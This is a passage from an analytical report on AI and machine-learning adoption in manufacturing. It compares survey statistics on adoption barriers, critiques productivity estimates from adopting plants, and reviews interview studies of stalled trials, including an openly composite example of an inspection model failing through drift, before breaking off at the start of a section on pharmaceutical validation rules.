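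Surveys of executives produce much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Allen cites a November 2025 survey of American business leaders in which firms using AI employed 78% of the workforce. AI World repeats an estimate that 90% of organisations invest in AI, which comes from the research arm of McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI.

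Much of the difference depends on whether a survey weights its results by firms or by employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect within a single Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which the 18% of firms that used AI had 32% of the employees. Some of the remaining difference comes from what counts as "use". The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among the American firms using AI, the most common purposes were sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). A needle maker whose sales staff write letters with a chatbot counts as a user in these surveys, even if its workers still inspect every needle by eye.

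### Why American and European firms seem to give different reasons

In the 2021 survey, American plant managers also reported what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Their answers look very different from Eurostat's results, especially on legal obstacles.

| Reason | US plants, 2021: share of all plants | EU manufacturers, 2024: share of all manufacturers | EU firms in most sectors, 2025: share of non-users that had considered AI |
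|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 43% | 3.9% | 38.4% |
| No clear use, or not useful | 28% | 2.0% | 17.8% |
| Lack of expertise | 12% | 7.5% | 70.3% |
| Employee attitudes | 9% | not reported | not reported |
| Unclear regulations, standards or legal consequences | 1% | 4.9% | 53.6% |
| Data protection and privacy | not reported | 4.4% | 52.7% |

Most of the contrast comes from the denominators. Eurostat's 53.6% for unclear legal consequences is a share of the firms that had considered AI but were not using it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the advisory AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that this group was only 11.1% of firms in 2025. Another 20% used AI, and the remaining 69% or so had neither used nor considered it, so they gave no reasons. As a share of all firms, lack of expertise drops from 70.3% to 7.8%, and unclear legal consequences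 from 53.6% to about 6%.

The 53.6% also includes shops, hotels and software companies. In 2024, 4.9% of all manufacturers cited legal consequences. If the manufacturers that had considered AI cited missing expertise as often as other such firms did that year (70.9%), then about 10.6% of manufacturers had considered it, and about 46% of those cited legal consequences. So manufacturers were probably slightly less worried about the law than other firms.

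The legal figure is still 4.9% in Europe against 1% in America. The American percentages add up to about 99%, counting the nearly 6% of managers who reported no barriers, which suggests that each manager chose one main obstacle, whereas European firms could give several. A firm that was mostly short of engineers and somewhat worried about the law would therefore appear in the European legal figure but not in the American one. This difference seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because legal worries would nearly always have to come second to something else, and they make up about one in seven of the reasons EU manufacturers gave.

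The questions differ too. American managers could choose uncertainty about government regulations or industry standards, while European firms could choose a lack of clarity about legal consequences, which might include who pays when a model fails. The American answers also predate the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Some of the remaining difference is probably real, but the figures can't separate the effect of European law from the effects of Europe's later survey date and broader question.

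The denominator also distorts the answer "not useful", because Eurostat collects reasons only from firms that considered AI, and a firm that sees no use for AI is unlikely to consider it. This weakens Markeviciute's inference, in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, that most medium-sized and large EU firms see AI's value because only about 2% call it useless. A study of euro-area firms, described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), found that smaller firms more often see AI as irrelevant to their operations. The American figure of 28% is a better guide to how many plants see no use for AI, though it is now five years old.

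Percentages based on small groups can also be unstable. In Bulgaria, where only 4.9% of firms had considered AI without using it, the share of those firms citing a lack of expertise rose from 61.6% in 2024 to 72.7% in 2025, while the share for the EU as a whole barely changed.

### Barriers that stop firms and barriers that slow them

Firms that have never tried AI may report different barriers from firms halfway through installing it. *Why do manufacturing firms struggle with artificial intelligence?* (2025) looks for this difference in the 2022 European Manufacturing Survey, using answers from 472 firms in Spain, Slovenia, Slovakia and Croatia. It groups barriers that firms tended to report together, then estimates how each group affected a firm's odds of using AI.

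A lack of resources, meaning money, infrastructure and skilled staff, kept firms from using AI at all. A lack of usefulness or fit held firms back only if they also lacked resources. This suggests that "no use case" often means that nobody at the firm has the time or skill to find one. Poor data and external constraints were mostly problems for firms already moving toward adoption. The survey observed each firm only once, so these stages are inferred by comparing firms rather than by following them over time.

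If that inference is right, a common complaint isn't necessarily what stops most firms from using AI. Eurostat's 2025 figures fit this. Among large firms, 8.1% cited unclear legal consequences, compared with about 6% of all firms, even though large firms are the most likely to use AI. They are more likely to have considered it seriously, and so to have sought legal advice.

German data are more directly relevant to caution. *Exploring AI adoption in manufacturing* (Heimberger, Horvat and colleagues) uses a 2021–22 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 10% of the firms contacted gave usable answers, and the analysis covers 1,130 of these 1,334 firms. Managers reported whether their software for process control, quality control, maintenance or internal logistics had "self-learning" functions, meaning that it could improve automatically without being explicitly programmed for each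 case. A firm with such software in at least one of these areas counted as using AI. As in the American survey, a manager whose model was trained once and no longer updates might answer no.

The researchers also scored how ready each firm was. Technological readiness covered data-producing systems, IT staff and data security. A firm got full marks on IT staff if at least 5% of its employees worked in IT. Organisational readiness covered digital skills, training, a culture of innovation and cooperation with others. Many firms scored fairly well but still did not use AI in production. Heimberger (2026) reports in her dissertation, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Production*, that organisational readiness raised the odds of use, and that the two kinds of readiness together raised them most.

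Firms may score as ready for AI but not use it because their managers are risk-averse, because those managers are waiting for better models, or because the score measures the wrong thing. Heimberger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their indicators reflect general digitalisation rather than AI. A firm could have modern planning software, plenty of IT staff and good security, and still have no labelled pictures of defects to train a model on.

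Readiness mattered mainly for smaller firms. Among larger ones, size and industry predicted AI use better than readiness did. Medium-sized firms used AI less than either small or large ones, whereas in the Eurostat figures use rises steadily with size. Use also depended heavily on how complex the firm's products were.

### What a stated reason can hide

Neither the American nor the European list of reasons includes "the model might fail" or "a failure would cost too much". Managers who reject a model because it might drift unnoticed, or because they fear blame, have to choose another answer. The American option on employee attitudes concerns the workforce, so a manager who is personally reluctant might not think to choose it.

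Manufacturers who answer "cost" in a survey may be including the cost of proving that the model works. In the earlier inspection example, the model saved $65,000 a year as long as it worked as tested. If the plant wants its money back within three years, the savings of $195,000 would cover $100,000 of equipment. If validation adds another $150,000, the total is $250,000 and the project misses that target. The manager would truthfully answer "cost", even though the savings would have covered the camera and the software.

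Manufacturers that report having "no use case" for AI may mean that no use meets their plant's standard. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 1% of defects, a plant needs to test it on about 300 defective parts without a single miss. A plant that makes 100 defective parts a year would need three years to collect them, or thirty years if its customer demanded a miss rate below 0.1%. Its manager might reasonably conclude that the plant has no use for AI.

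Manufacturers that cite "lack of expertise" probably lack people to check models more than people to build them. Fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers developed their own AI in 2024, and about 6% used commercial products off the shelf. Most of the others would need someone to test a supplier's claims and notice when the model got worse. A plant without such a person can reasonably expect more of this decline to go unnoticed, so it might refuse because of a higher expected cost rather than risk aversion.

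Many managers surely give their real reasons for not using AI. The OECD cites the example of spinning machines in textile mills, where adding sensors to predict breakdowns may cost more than repairing or replacing the machines. Stated reasons are also somewhat related to behaviour. American plants that did not report a lack of expertise used about 8% more AI than similar plants that did. The difference is small, and causation could run either way, since using AI is one way to gain expertise.

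Cost and the lack of a clear use together account for 71% of the American managers' answers. If all of these managers meant their answers literally, risk aversion would play little part. If half were describing the cost of validation or an extremely low tolerance for escapes, reliability would be the largest obstacle. The answers are consistent with both possibilities. Surveys could distinguish them by asking how many escapes a plant would accept, how much of the quoted cost is for testing, and whether the manager would buy the same system if the supplier agreed to pay for its mistakes.

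## What happened to the output of plants that adopted

A J-curve is an early loss followed by later gains, named for the shape of the graph. Economists had found one among listed US companies that invested in software and research. If machine learning follows the same path in factories, a manager who refuses it may be avoiding a real loss of output and need not be risk-averse. McElheran and colleagues tested whether it does by linking their 2021 survey of plant managers to the same plants' accounts.

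### How the researchers compared plants

The plants in the linked data were on average 29 years old and made $11 million in profit. The researchers combined each plant's answers about its use of AI into an index, scaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely plants differ. The results below compare plants one standard deviation apart on this index.

The main outcome is value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials, energy and other purchases. Comparing value added across plants with the same number of workers shows differences in labour productivity. Comparing plants that also have the same amount of equipment shows differences in total-factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined.

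A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Firms reported their AI use for 2017, and the researchers assumed the firms had used essentially none in 2012. This let the researchers compare each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as a good location. The AI measure is based on the older, shorter Census list of technologies.

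### A loss of 1% to 2% for the typical user

Plants with more AI had about 10% more value added, even allowing for their use of other analytics, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared when they were compared with plants of the same size and industry. When management practices, education levels, unionisation, plant age, production type and stock of equipment were also held constant, more AI went with 1.33% lower total-factor productivity. The comparison has to account for equipment because plants with more AI also own more machinery, which should raise their output.

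The results from the firm panel were similar. Between 2012 and 2017, firms that took up more AI lost 1.9% of value added and 2.6% of sales relative to the levels expected from their inputs.

Hidden differences between plants could bias these figures in either direction. Well-run plants may adopt first, which would hide part of the loss. Struggling plants may instead turn to AI as a remedy, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Weak evidence supports the second pattern, since plants with lower labour productivity in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021.

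### Where the 44% comes from

To deal with hidden differences, McElheran and colleagues used an instrument, meaning something that affects a plant's output only by changing how much AI it uses. Their instrument was whether a plant's managers named a lack of AI expertise when the survey asked about barriers. They argue that AI skills make AI cheaper to adopt but don't make anyone better at running a factory. Most of the managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, so their companies probably didn't hire them for AI skills.

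Plants that did not report a lack of expertise used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and had about 6% lower labour productivity. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to this small difference in AI use, then divides by 0.083 to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. This gives a 54% loss of labour productivity, and the same steps give a 44% loss of total-factor productivity.

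| One standard deviation more AI | Ordinary comparison with controls | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Total-factor productivity | −1.3% | −44% |
| Labour productivity | −0.3%, not distinguishable from zero | −54% |
| Yearly profit | +$82,000, not distinguishable from zero | −$11.3 million |
| Yearly change in work-in-progress stock | not reported | +$2.9 million |
| Industrial robots | not reported | +51% |
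| Employees | not reported | −43% |

Even if the method is sound, the 44% estimate applies to marginal adopters, the plants that took up AI only because their managers saw no skills gap. They make up about 3% of the sample. They are more likely than the average plant to belong to a larger firm and to spend heavily on cloud computing, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised, so they probably had little good data to train a model on. The estimate doesn't reflect digitally advanced plants that would have adopted AI anyway, or plants that would have refused it regardless.

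### Is the instrument valid?

Dividing by 0.083 multiplies any error by twelve. If the plants that did not report a lack of expertise were 1% less productive for an unrelated reason, the method would turn that difference into an apparent 11% loss from AI.

Managers seem to have named one main barrier each, so most of those who did not name a lack of expertise named cost or the lack of a clear use. Plants that can't afford AI may have been less productive to begin with. McElheran and colleagues address the opposite worry, that plants lacking AI expertise are badly run, by showing that these plants were the more productive ones. That answers their worry, but the same pattern would appear if the plants citing cost were in trouble.

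The instrument also partly measures AI use. Nearly 6% of managers answered that AI was already widely used at their plant, and they too count as not lacking expertise. By a rough calculation, this group accounts for almost half of the difference in AI use between plants that count as lacking expertise and those that don't. When the researchers used that answer alone as an instrument, they found no loss.

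The study's best test of its instrument looks at plants where the instrument should not work. Job shops, which make small custom batches, and firms with a single plant have little use for AI whatever their managers know. In both groups, the answer about expertise did not predict AI use, so any link between that answer and productivity would have to come through something other than AI. The productivity differences were 2% and 1%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. But the estimates are imprecise, and among job shops the true difference could be as large as 8%, which is more than the 6% gap that the whole analysis rests on.

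Using AI may also change what managers report. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of adoption in 15 EU countries, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) warn that growing use could create skill shortages. If American plants discovered their lack of expertise only after installing AI, the measured difference in AI use between the two groups would be too small, and dividing by it would exaggerate the loss.

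The losses of 1% to 2% are therefore the safer guide to how the typical user fared. The 44% figure is reasonable evidence that some poorly prepared plants did badly, but it is not a reliable estimate of how badly they did.

McElheran and colleagues have also become more careful in describing their results. In April 2025, they reported "causal evidence" of a J-curve and a loss of more than 60 percentage points. By July, they had dropped the word "causal" from the summary and put the loss at 44%. In December, they wrote that they were not trying to produce definitive causal estimates, although they still concluded that adoption "robustly causes" losses. The underlying estimate was −0.587 on a logarithmic scale in every draft. The April draft treated that number almost directly as a percentage, which is accurate only for small changes. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in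 manufacturing firms* still gives the figure of about 60.

### Stock, robots and jobs

Adopting plants also bought robots, cut jobs and built up work in progress (unfinished parts waiting between steps), which suggests that they were reorganising production. The estimated sizes in the table come from the same instrument, so the same doubt applies to them.

The extra stock is the most interesting change for a study of caution, because American factories have spent decades reducing stock. In lean production, a system developed at Toyota, managers keep stock low so that faults show up quickly. Managers who no longer trust one step have a reason to hold more. If a learned model might halt the needle grinder without warning, a few trays of ground needles will keep the later steps running. McElheran and colleagues mention a similar precaution, running a backup line in case the AI fails.

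If that is why stock rose, part of the loss from AI comes from guarding against its failures. However, stock also rises if one step speeds up and the next can't keep pace, or if the new system keeps breaking down. The accounts give only a total value for each plant, so telling these explanations apart would require knowing where the parts were waiting. Trays kept after the AI-controlled step protect the rest of the line, whereas trays piling up before it mean that the step is too slow or often stops. It would also help to know whether the stock shrank as the system proved reliable.

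### Why older plants lost more

Nearly all of the instrumented loss comes from plants at least 25 years old, whose total-factor productivity fell by an estimated 68%. The researchers found no clear effect at younger plants. Older firms also did worse in the firm panel, where the estimates don't depend on the instrument. Those estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years gained from AI and older ones lost.

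One reason may be that older plants gave up useful routines. At these plants, greater AI use was associated with fewer structured management practices. In particular, fewer production workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to fix the process for everyone. A plant that replaces such workers with a model may also lose their notes.

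To estimate the effect of losing these routines, the researchers used an experiment in Indian factories that measured how much productivity rose when management improved. Applied to the older American plants, its result implies that losing the routines cut productivity by 32%. The total loss was 68%, so they conclude that losing the routines explains about half of it.

Successive percentage losses can't simply be added. A 32% loss takes a plant from 100 to 68, and other causes must then remove more than half of what remains to bring it down to 32. Losses do add up on a logarithmic scale, where the routines explain about a third of the total loss, the figure McElheran and colleagues gave in April 2025. Even that assumes that American plants lose as much by dropping these routines as Indian factories gained by adopting them.

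### Later growth among the survivors

The evidence for the rising part of the J-curve comes from the firm data. Among firms still operating in 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over those four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew 0.8% more, revenue 0.5% more and labour productivity 0.3% more. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5% over the same period. The advantage in labour productivity was about 2% for the youngest firms and smaller for older ones.

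AI users had lost 2.6% of sales by 2017 and then gained only about 0.5% on other firms by 2021. The two estimates use different controls, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the average AI user had not yet made up its loss. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify when AI begins to pay off.

Leaving out firms that closed may also make the gains look larger than they were. If AI caused one extra firm in a hundred to shut down, the lost jobs would cancel the 0.8% gain in employment among the surviving firms. The researchers don't report closures separately for firms with and without AI, and they concede that the growth figures are probably somewhat too high.

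### Other countries and newer systems

Studies of other firms disagree about whether AI helps at all.

The clearest gain is reported in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 12,000 European and American firms outside finance between 2019 and 2024. The paper predicts each European firm's AI use from that of similar American firms, and finds that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms.

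This conflicts less with the American findings than it seems. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to more capital per worker, which raises labour productivity even if the plant uses its inputs no better than before. The American loss became clear only when the researchers accounted for equipment. The European survey also covered shops and software firms as well as factories, and it counted firms that use "big data analytics", much of which the American survey would have classed as predictive analytics rather than AI.

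Duran-Vanegas's *Early AI Adoption and Firm Productivity Growth in a Middle-Income Economy* found that early users of AI in Colombian manufacturing raised their labour productivity by 16% more than comparable firms between 2016 and 2019. Matching firms on past performance makes the comparison fairer, but it can't remove every hidden difference. *AI-Driven Productivity Gains* (2023) reports a much larger effect in manufacturing, where a 1% rise in AI penetration raised total-factor productivity by 14.2%. Taken literally, this means a 10% rise would more than double a firm's productivity, which is hard to believe.

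Other studies found little or no clear gain in productivity. The Dais' *Waiting for Takeoff*, a Canadian study of firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2021, found no conclusive effect on productivity one to two years later. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025), which used Irish data for 2013 to 2024, found average gains that were small, late and short-lived. Firms did better when they used AI for marketing, administration and computer security, none of which are production-line uses.

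Only one of these results concerns risk rather than the average. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reports that French firms using predictive AI had more volatile productivity growth, mostly where they had bought the AI rather than developed it. Most manufacturers buy their AI, and a risk-averse owner would see the greater volatility as a drawback.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that datasets can lead to opposite conclusions because they measure different things, such as inventing AI versus using it, or building skills in-house versus buying them from outside.

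Results also depend on the period studied. The American performance data end in 2022, so they describe AI from before language models spread. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found that AI investment, measured by the number of employees with AI skills, was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. ITIF, a technology policy institute, puts the effect at an additional 7.5 percentage points of total-factor productivity growth from 2018 to 2024 for each standard deviation of growth in a firm's share of AI workers.

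That is good evidence that AI benefits firms more now than it did, at least those that hire their own specialists. Babina and colleagues trace the gains to firm-specific knowledge that AI workers help create. Older American plants seem to have lost that kind of knowledge when they adopted AI. A plant that buys a ready-made inspection system and stops using its whiteboards could therefore still lose output today, even if the system's model is accurate.

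Firms may now spend less on equipment when they adopt AI. In a survey of US executives, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues found that the typical firm adds little capital and mostly rents its AI. Renting works for a chatbot in the sales office, but a learned model on a grinder still needs sensors, wiring and often a robot. The 2021 plants may therefore be a better guide to the cost of such a model than today's average firm.

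### Was caution rational?

An old plant with few digital records was probably right to refuse AI between 2012 and 2021, judging by the average loss alone. This holds even if the 44% estimate is much too high, because the two comparisons that don't use the instrument also show losses. A young firm that refused AI probably missed out on a gain.

Later growth would justify the early loss only if it were large or lasted a long time. At 10% interest, a plant that lost 1.9% of its output for four years and then produced 1.9% more than it would have without AI would need about six and a half years of these gains to break even. A manager who expected cheaper and better systems within that time also had a reason to wait.

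The best choice for one plant may not be the best for the whole firm. Using the same kind of instrument, McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had 40% higher labour productivity when their sister plants used it. The size of this effect is as doubtful as that of the other instrumented results, but if even a small part of it is real, the adopting plant bears a loss while others in the firm gain. Its manager would then have good reason to refuse a system that head office wants. Fear of blame would lead to the same disagreement, so finding that plant managers are more cautious than head office would not show whether the cause is that fear or the plant's expected loss.

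## What managers and engineers say in interviews: why trials stop

Surveys and plant accounts compare plants that use machine learning with plants that don't, but they contain little about plants that tried a model and gave up. In interviews, managers and engineers can describe what went wrong and in what order. But researchers have mostly interviewed people whose trials continued, so the evidence is better on the problems that threaten a trial than on the decision to end one.

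### A year of work before the first prototype

The best-documented trials come from Germany. Stohr, Ollig and colleagues interviewed 23 people between December 2018 and December 2019 for their study of predictive maintenance, *Generative mechanisms of AI implementation*. Nine worked at a premium car maker that wanted to spend less on maintaining its pressure-casting tools. The other 14 took part in a publicly funded project in which researchers helped four medium-sized machine makers that hoped to sell failure prediction as a feature of their machines.

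The machine makers' project began in February 2018, but most of its data was not ready until January 2019. The first prototypes followed a month later. The car maker's team chose its uses by January 2019, finished preparing data in September and had prototypes in December. A data scientist there complained that colleagues had built elaborate models "instead of doing their homework and improving the data quality". One machine maker could not read its own data at first because an outside software supplier had encrypted it. Others found that their sensors did not record what a model would need, such as gearbox vibration. In *Adopting Artificial-Intelligence Systems in Manufacturing*, May, Cassel and colleagues asked 26 European practitioners which phases were hardest. Most named data preparation and few named building the model.

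Mechanics were often reluctant to help. A manager at the car maker described their fear "that my professional know-how is replaced by a data model". Their reluctance made the models worse, because the data scientists needed mechanics to interpret the results and train the models. Tan and Hoffmann add that works councils, which represent employees, worry about surveillance as well as jobs. The fear of losing jobs may be somewhat exaggerated. In nearly 100 case studies from manufacturing and finance, the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* found that firms had reorganised jobs more often than they had eliminated them.

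### Safety, secrecy and software that nobody can inspect

Aircraft suppliers have further reasons for caution. Mascarenhas Assad and Koya (2025) conducted 13 interviews on aerospace manufacturing in the United Kingdom for *Exploring the adoption of machine learning based manufacturing methods*. Six were pilots to test the questions. The other seven were with three employees of one aircraft-equipment maker, one employee of another and three outside experts.

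One employee expected regulation to be an obstacle because nobody can be certain what the software is doing internally, and thought suppliers would have to prove themselves trustworthy. Another said the firm can't put data about some of its parts into a cloud analytics service because those parts fall under American arms-export rules (ITAR). A firm that can't rent such a service has more reason to wait.

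Six of the seven interviewees called data security a major issue. The seventh, an expert, said of maintenance records, "who cares it's just maintenance data".

None of the seven interviewees mentioned the cost of investment or the difficulty of connecting new software to old systems, although Mascarenhas Assad and Koya had found both in earlier research, and cost was the most common answer in the American plant survey. Not much follows from this, because if one person in five would normally mention a problem, there is about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that none of seven interviewees would.

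Makers of heavy machinery for places such as mines and forests put safety first. In *Enablers and barriers to AI adoption*, Valtonen, Kokkonen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these manufacturers and found that adoption depended less on how mature the technology was than on safety requirements, complex regulation, organisational ability and human expertise. The firms kept people involved in decisions and gave the AI a larger role as their confidence in it grew. Simulation helped them gain that confidence because, as a Finnish manufacturer explained, "You cannot test the software using physical machines."

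Part of this study concerns AI inside the machines the firms sell, where a failure could injure a customer's operator. Its findings therefore apply only loosely to an inspection station, where the worst outcome is usually a missed defect. Heavy machines are also highly customised, so data from one may not help much with the next. Gradual adoption could reflect risk aversion, but a risk-neutral firm that could learn about reliability only through use would also start small.

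### One trial from demonstration to stop

None of these researchers followed a single trial to its end. The trial below is a composite, set in an imaginary plant that makes fuel injector needles. Most of its problems come from engineers' or researchers' descriptions of real firms.

An engineer photographs needles from one grinder, some good and some deliberately scratched, and trains a model that sorts nearly all of them correctly. An electronics company in a study by Faubel and Schmid (2024), in *MLOps*, built a dataset in a similar way. Staff photographed correctly placed wires, then inserted them wrongly and photographed them again. An architect there said that "the performance was really good". Staged pictures are a sensible way to start when real defects are rare, but they include only the faults the staff thought of.

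The plant then wants to use the model on a second, older grinder, which has different lighting, no place to mount a camera, and control software that doesn't export data. Connecting it takes five months, during which the model produces nothing useful.

Soon after the second camera starts running, the plant changes its steel supplier. The new steel scratches differently, and the model begins to let bad needles through. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) describes a similar failure in a real inspection system. Slight damage to a printer's ink dispenser smudged the printing on products, a type of defect the model had not learned. The engineers had too few pictures of the new defect to retrain the model properly, and the retrained version did better on recent products but worse on the original test pictures. A plant in this position has to choose between a model that fails on new parts and one that no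 longer passes its old test.

Other changes are harder to notice. An employee of a control-systems maker told Faubel and Schmid that valves gradually behave differently as they age, and that it's hard to tell whether the model or the underlying data is at fault. An operator may also change something in the plant without telling the people who look after the model.

At the needle plant, an engine maker finds several bad needles and complains. The quality department thinks the data team should have noticed the problem. The data team replies that nobody told it about the new steel. Neither team has clear authority to retrain the model or switch it off, and the quality manager does not want to sign for a system somebody else built. The earlier theory described this fear of blame, but here the manager has a specific reason for it, which is being responsible for errors without being able to correct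 them.

Meanwhile, the research grant that paid for the trial runs out. The plant manager would have to pay for upkeep from the operating budget, which already covers the inspectors. Railey, an employee of Chevron Phillips Chemical, warned in the talk *The Challenges of Operationalizing Machine Learning/AI in Industry* (2024) that upkeep can turn enthusiasm into frustration even after a successful trial. In the earlier inspection example, the model was worth having only if monitoring cost less than about $59,000 a year, which would not pay for a full-time engineer in the United States or Germany. The manager declines to pay, and the cameras stay off after the next maintenance shutdown, though nobody formally declares the trial a failure.

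If surveyed a month later, this manager would truthfully answer "cost" or "lack of expertise", although the plant could have afforded the model if the steel had never changed.

### Which of these reasons concern reliability

One way to sort the reasons is to ask whether a more reliable model would have removed them.

| Trouble | Would a more reliable model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Training pictures staged on one machine | Yes, if the model also coped with other machines and unexpected flaws |
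| New steel, a damaged part or an ageing valve | Yes, if the model stayed accurate or returned "undecided" |
| Encrypted data, missing sensors or old machines | No |
| Export rules that forbid cloud services | No |
| Workers' fear for their jobs | No, and it might increase the fear |
| No clear owner | Partly, because there would be fewer failures to argue over |
| No money for upkeep | Partly, because the model would need less monitoring and retraining |

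Suppliers often describe the last two as purely organisational. At an industry panel reported in Control Global's *Why industrial AI adoption stalls and how to unstick it* (2026), a director at the automation company Yokogawa suggested to the speakers that "organizational ownership" is a bigger barrier than technology or cybersecurity. In *Governed Action At Machine Speed*, Chayanam (2026) also blames unclear ownership and poor adoption more than bad algorithms.

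Both may be right about what finally stops a project, but a learned model needs an owner largely because of drift. A camera that compares a gap with a fixed limit also needs maintenance, but that limit doesn't change with a new steel supplier. *Why enterprise AI in manufacturing is stuck at the pilot stage* (Wang, 2026) reports that speakers at a Taiwanese industry forum came closer to this view, agreeing that expansion depends less on a model's capability than on whether companies can trust it in operation.

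Generative AI, which produces text, code or designs, raises similar worries. In *Company perspectives of generative artificial intelligence in industrial work*, seven representatives of three industrial firms were positive about it but concerned about trust, safety, acceptability and whether it would work with their other systems.

### What firms that went ahead did differently

Some firms did get models into regular use. Faubel and Schmid interviewed staff at the electronics firm, the control-systems maker and a car manufacturer, all large European companies. Each had a dedicated team for running models and a defined process for putting them into production, so in effect they had settled who was responsible for a model before any particular one failed.

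The three firms had not solved drift. One data scientist described the company's monitoring as "very basic", and automatic retraining was still at an early stage at all three. People still had to notice changes in the plant and work out what had caused them. These firms had an advantage because they paid somebody to do this. Large firms can afford it more easily, since one team can look after many models.

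The German car maker began with projects whose benefits mechanics could see. One predicted when cutting tools would break, and a manager thought its success had made colleagues more interested in the technology. The company also set up a cross-department project so that no single department would control the work. Later it limited the freedom to experiment and concentrated on fewer uses. A manager at one of the machine makers described winning over colleagues as "internal customer acquisition", with endless meetings and presentations.

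All four machine makers finished with working prototypes, but Stohr and colleagues report that only some developed these into production-ready systems. The public money let staff experiment without a full business case, which helped them learn. It probably also let some prototypes get further than the companies would have paid for themselves.

A third approach limits the damage a model can do. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes learned models that choose machine settings in one company's polymer plants. The company sets the conditions for retraining separately at each plant, because equipment, suppliers and surroundings differ. A conventional fallback controller took over while engineers were replacing models, and during an early installation when the model chose settings outside the range operators were comfortable with.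 Production continued each time.

Operators could also refuse a new model. The paper reports that operators at one plant rejected 23% of the 15 models they evaluated over six months, but 23% of 15 is 3.45, so the true count must be three or four. These figures come from the company's own dashboards. Still, the design should appeal to a risk-averse manager, since at worst the plant is left with the old controller.

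Burggräf, Steinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning implementation in small and medium-sized enterprises*, examined what distinguishes smaller firms that go ahead with machine learning. Sixty people, about a fifth of those contacted, completed an online questionnaire in 2023, and mechanical engineering was the largest sector. Firms were more likely to plan further use of machine learning if they considered it important, were willing to pay for it and were ready to analyse data. Earlier experience with machine learning made no clear difference.

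The first two results are weaker than they sound. The questionnaire measured willingness to pay by asking whether the firm would hire staff or outside suppliers to implement machine learning, which is almost the same as asking whether it planned to adopt it. It measured data readiness by asking about qualified staff, the number of departments involved and how well equipped the firm felt, but not about the quality of its data. The study does show that firms already committing money and people to machine learning expect to do more. The result on experience is more interesting, because trials may lead some firms to continue and others to stop, but 60 answers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

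### What interviews add to surveys, and where they mislead

Interviews can reveal the order of events. At the needle plant, for example, drift caused the expense that the manager would have reported. Interviews can also reveal disagreements within a firm, which a survey misses if one manager answers for the whole plant. Vegter, Blok and Wesselink, in *Process industry disrupted*, spent time with staff at a chemical plant before it introduced a data-analysis tool and at a pharmaceutical plant after it had introduced one. Engineers treated the plant as a technical system to keep altering, while operators worked more closely with the process from day to day. The tool could let engineers redesign the operators' work. Managers may therefore complain that operators use a tool badly when its developers never considered how operators work.

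The same study shows how firms select themselves into this kind of research. Vegter and colleagues built relationships with six suitable companies, but managers at four of them eventually declined to take part because they found the plans too academic or too exploratory. Most of the companies approached had no AI yet, and those with new tools were not ready to open them to scrutiny. A company that has just abandoned an expensive trial probably has even less reason to invite researchers in.

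Other samples are skewed the same way. Faubel and Schmid approached companies they already knew that ran models on a large scale, and a contact at each company chose the interviewees. May and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, and nearly nine in ten of their respondents worked in research and development. None said no when asked whether AI had been worth the money. That is plausible for people who still work on AI systems, but it can't show how often such systems aren't worth the money.

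Interviewees also have reasons to favor certain explanations. A manager who never budgeted for upkeep may prefer to say that the model was unreliable, and an engineer who built a poor model may prefer to blame resistance on the shop floor. Suppliers have a financial interest in blaming their customers' lack of readiness rather than their own technology. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage of the panel on stalled projects, and the speakers came from two start-ups and a firm that connects start-ups with large companies. One speaker said that only about 30% of trials lead to large-scale use.

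Even if that figure is right, the other 70% of trials weren't necessarily mistakes, because a firm that uses trials to learn whether a model suits its plant should expect to stop many of them. Interviewers could separate sensible stops from excessive caution by asking what each trial had revealed.

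## What a model must prove before it may run: validation rules

Validation rules are good evidence of what regulators and buyers demand of a learned model. Because an inspector or a customer will check the plant against them, they are more exact than interviews with managers, who rarely give a number when they say a model must be reliable. A plant may still think the rules it follows are too strict or too lax.

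Drug manufacturers follow especially detailed rules, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European rules on computer systems in medicine factories date from 2011. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) published a six-page draft on AI, *Annex 22*, for comment. Medicines inspectorates in many countries agree on common standards through PIC/S. Manufacturers anywhere in the world have to meet EU rules if they export to the EU (Drapeau 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*).

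### The draft rules for medicine factories

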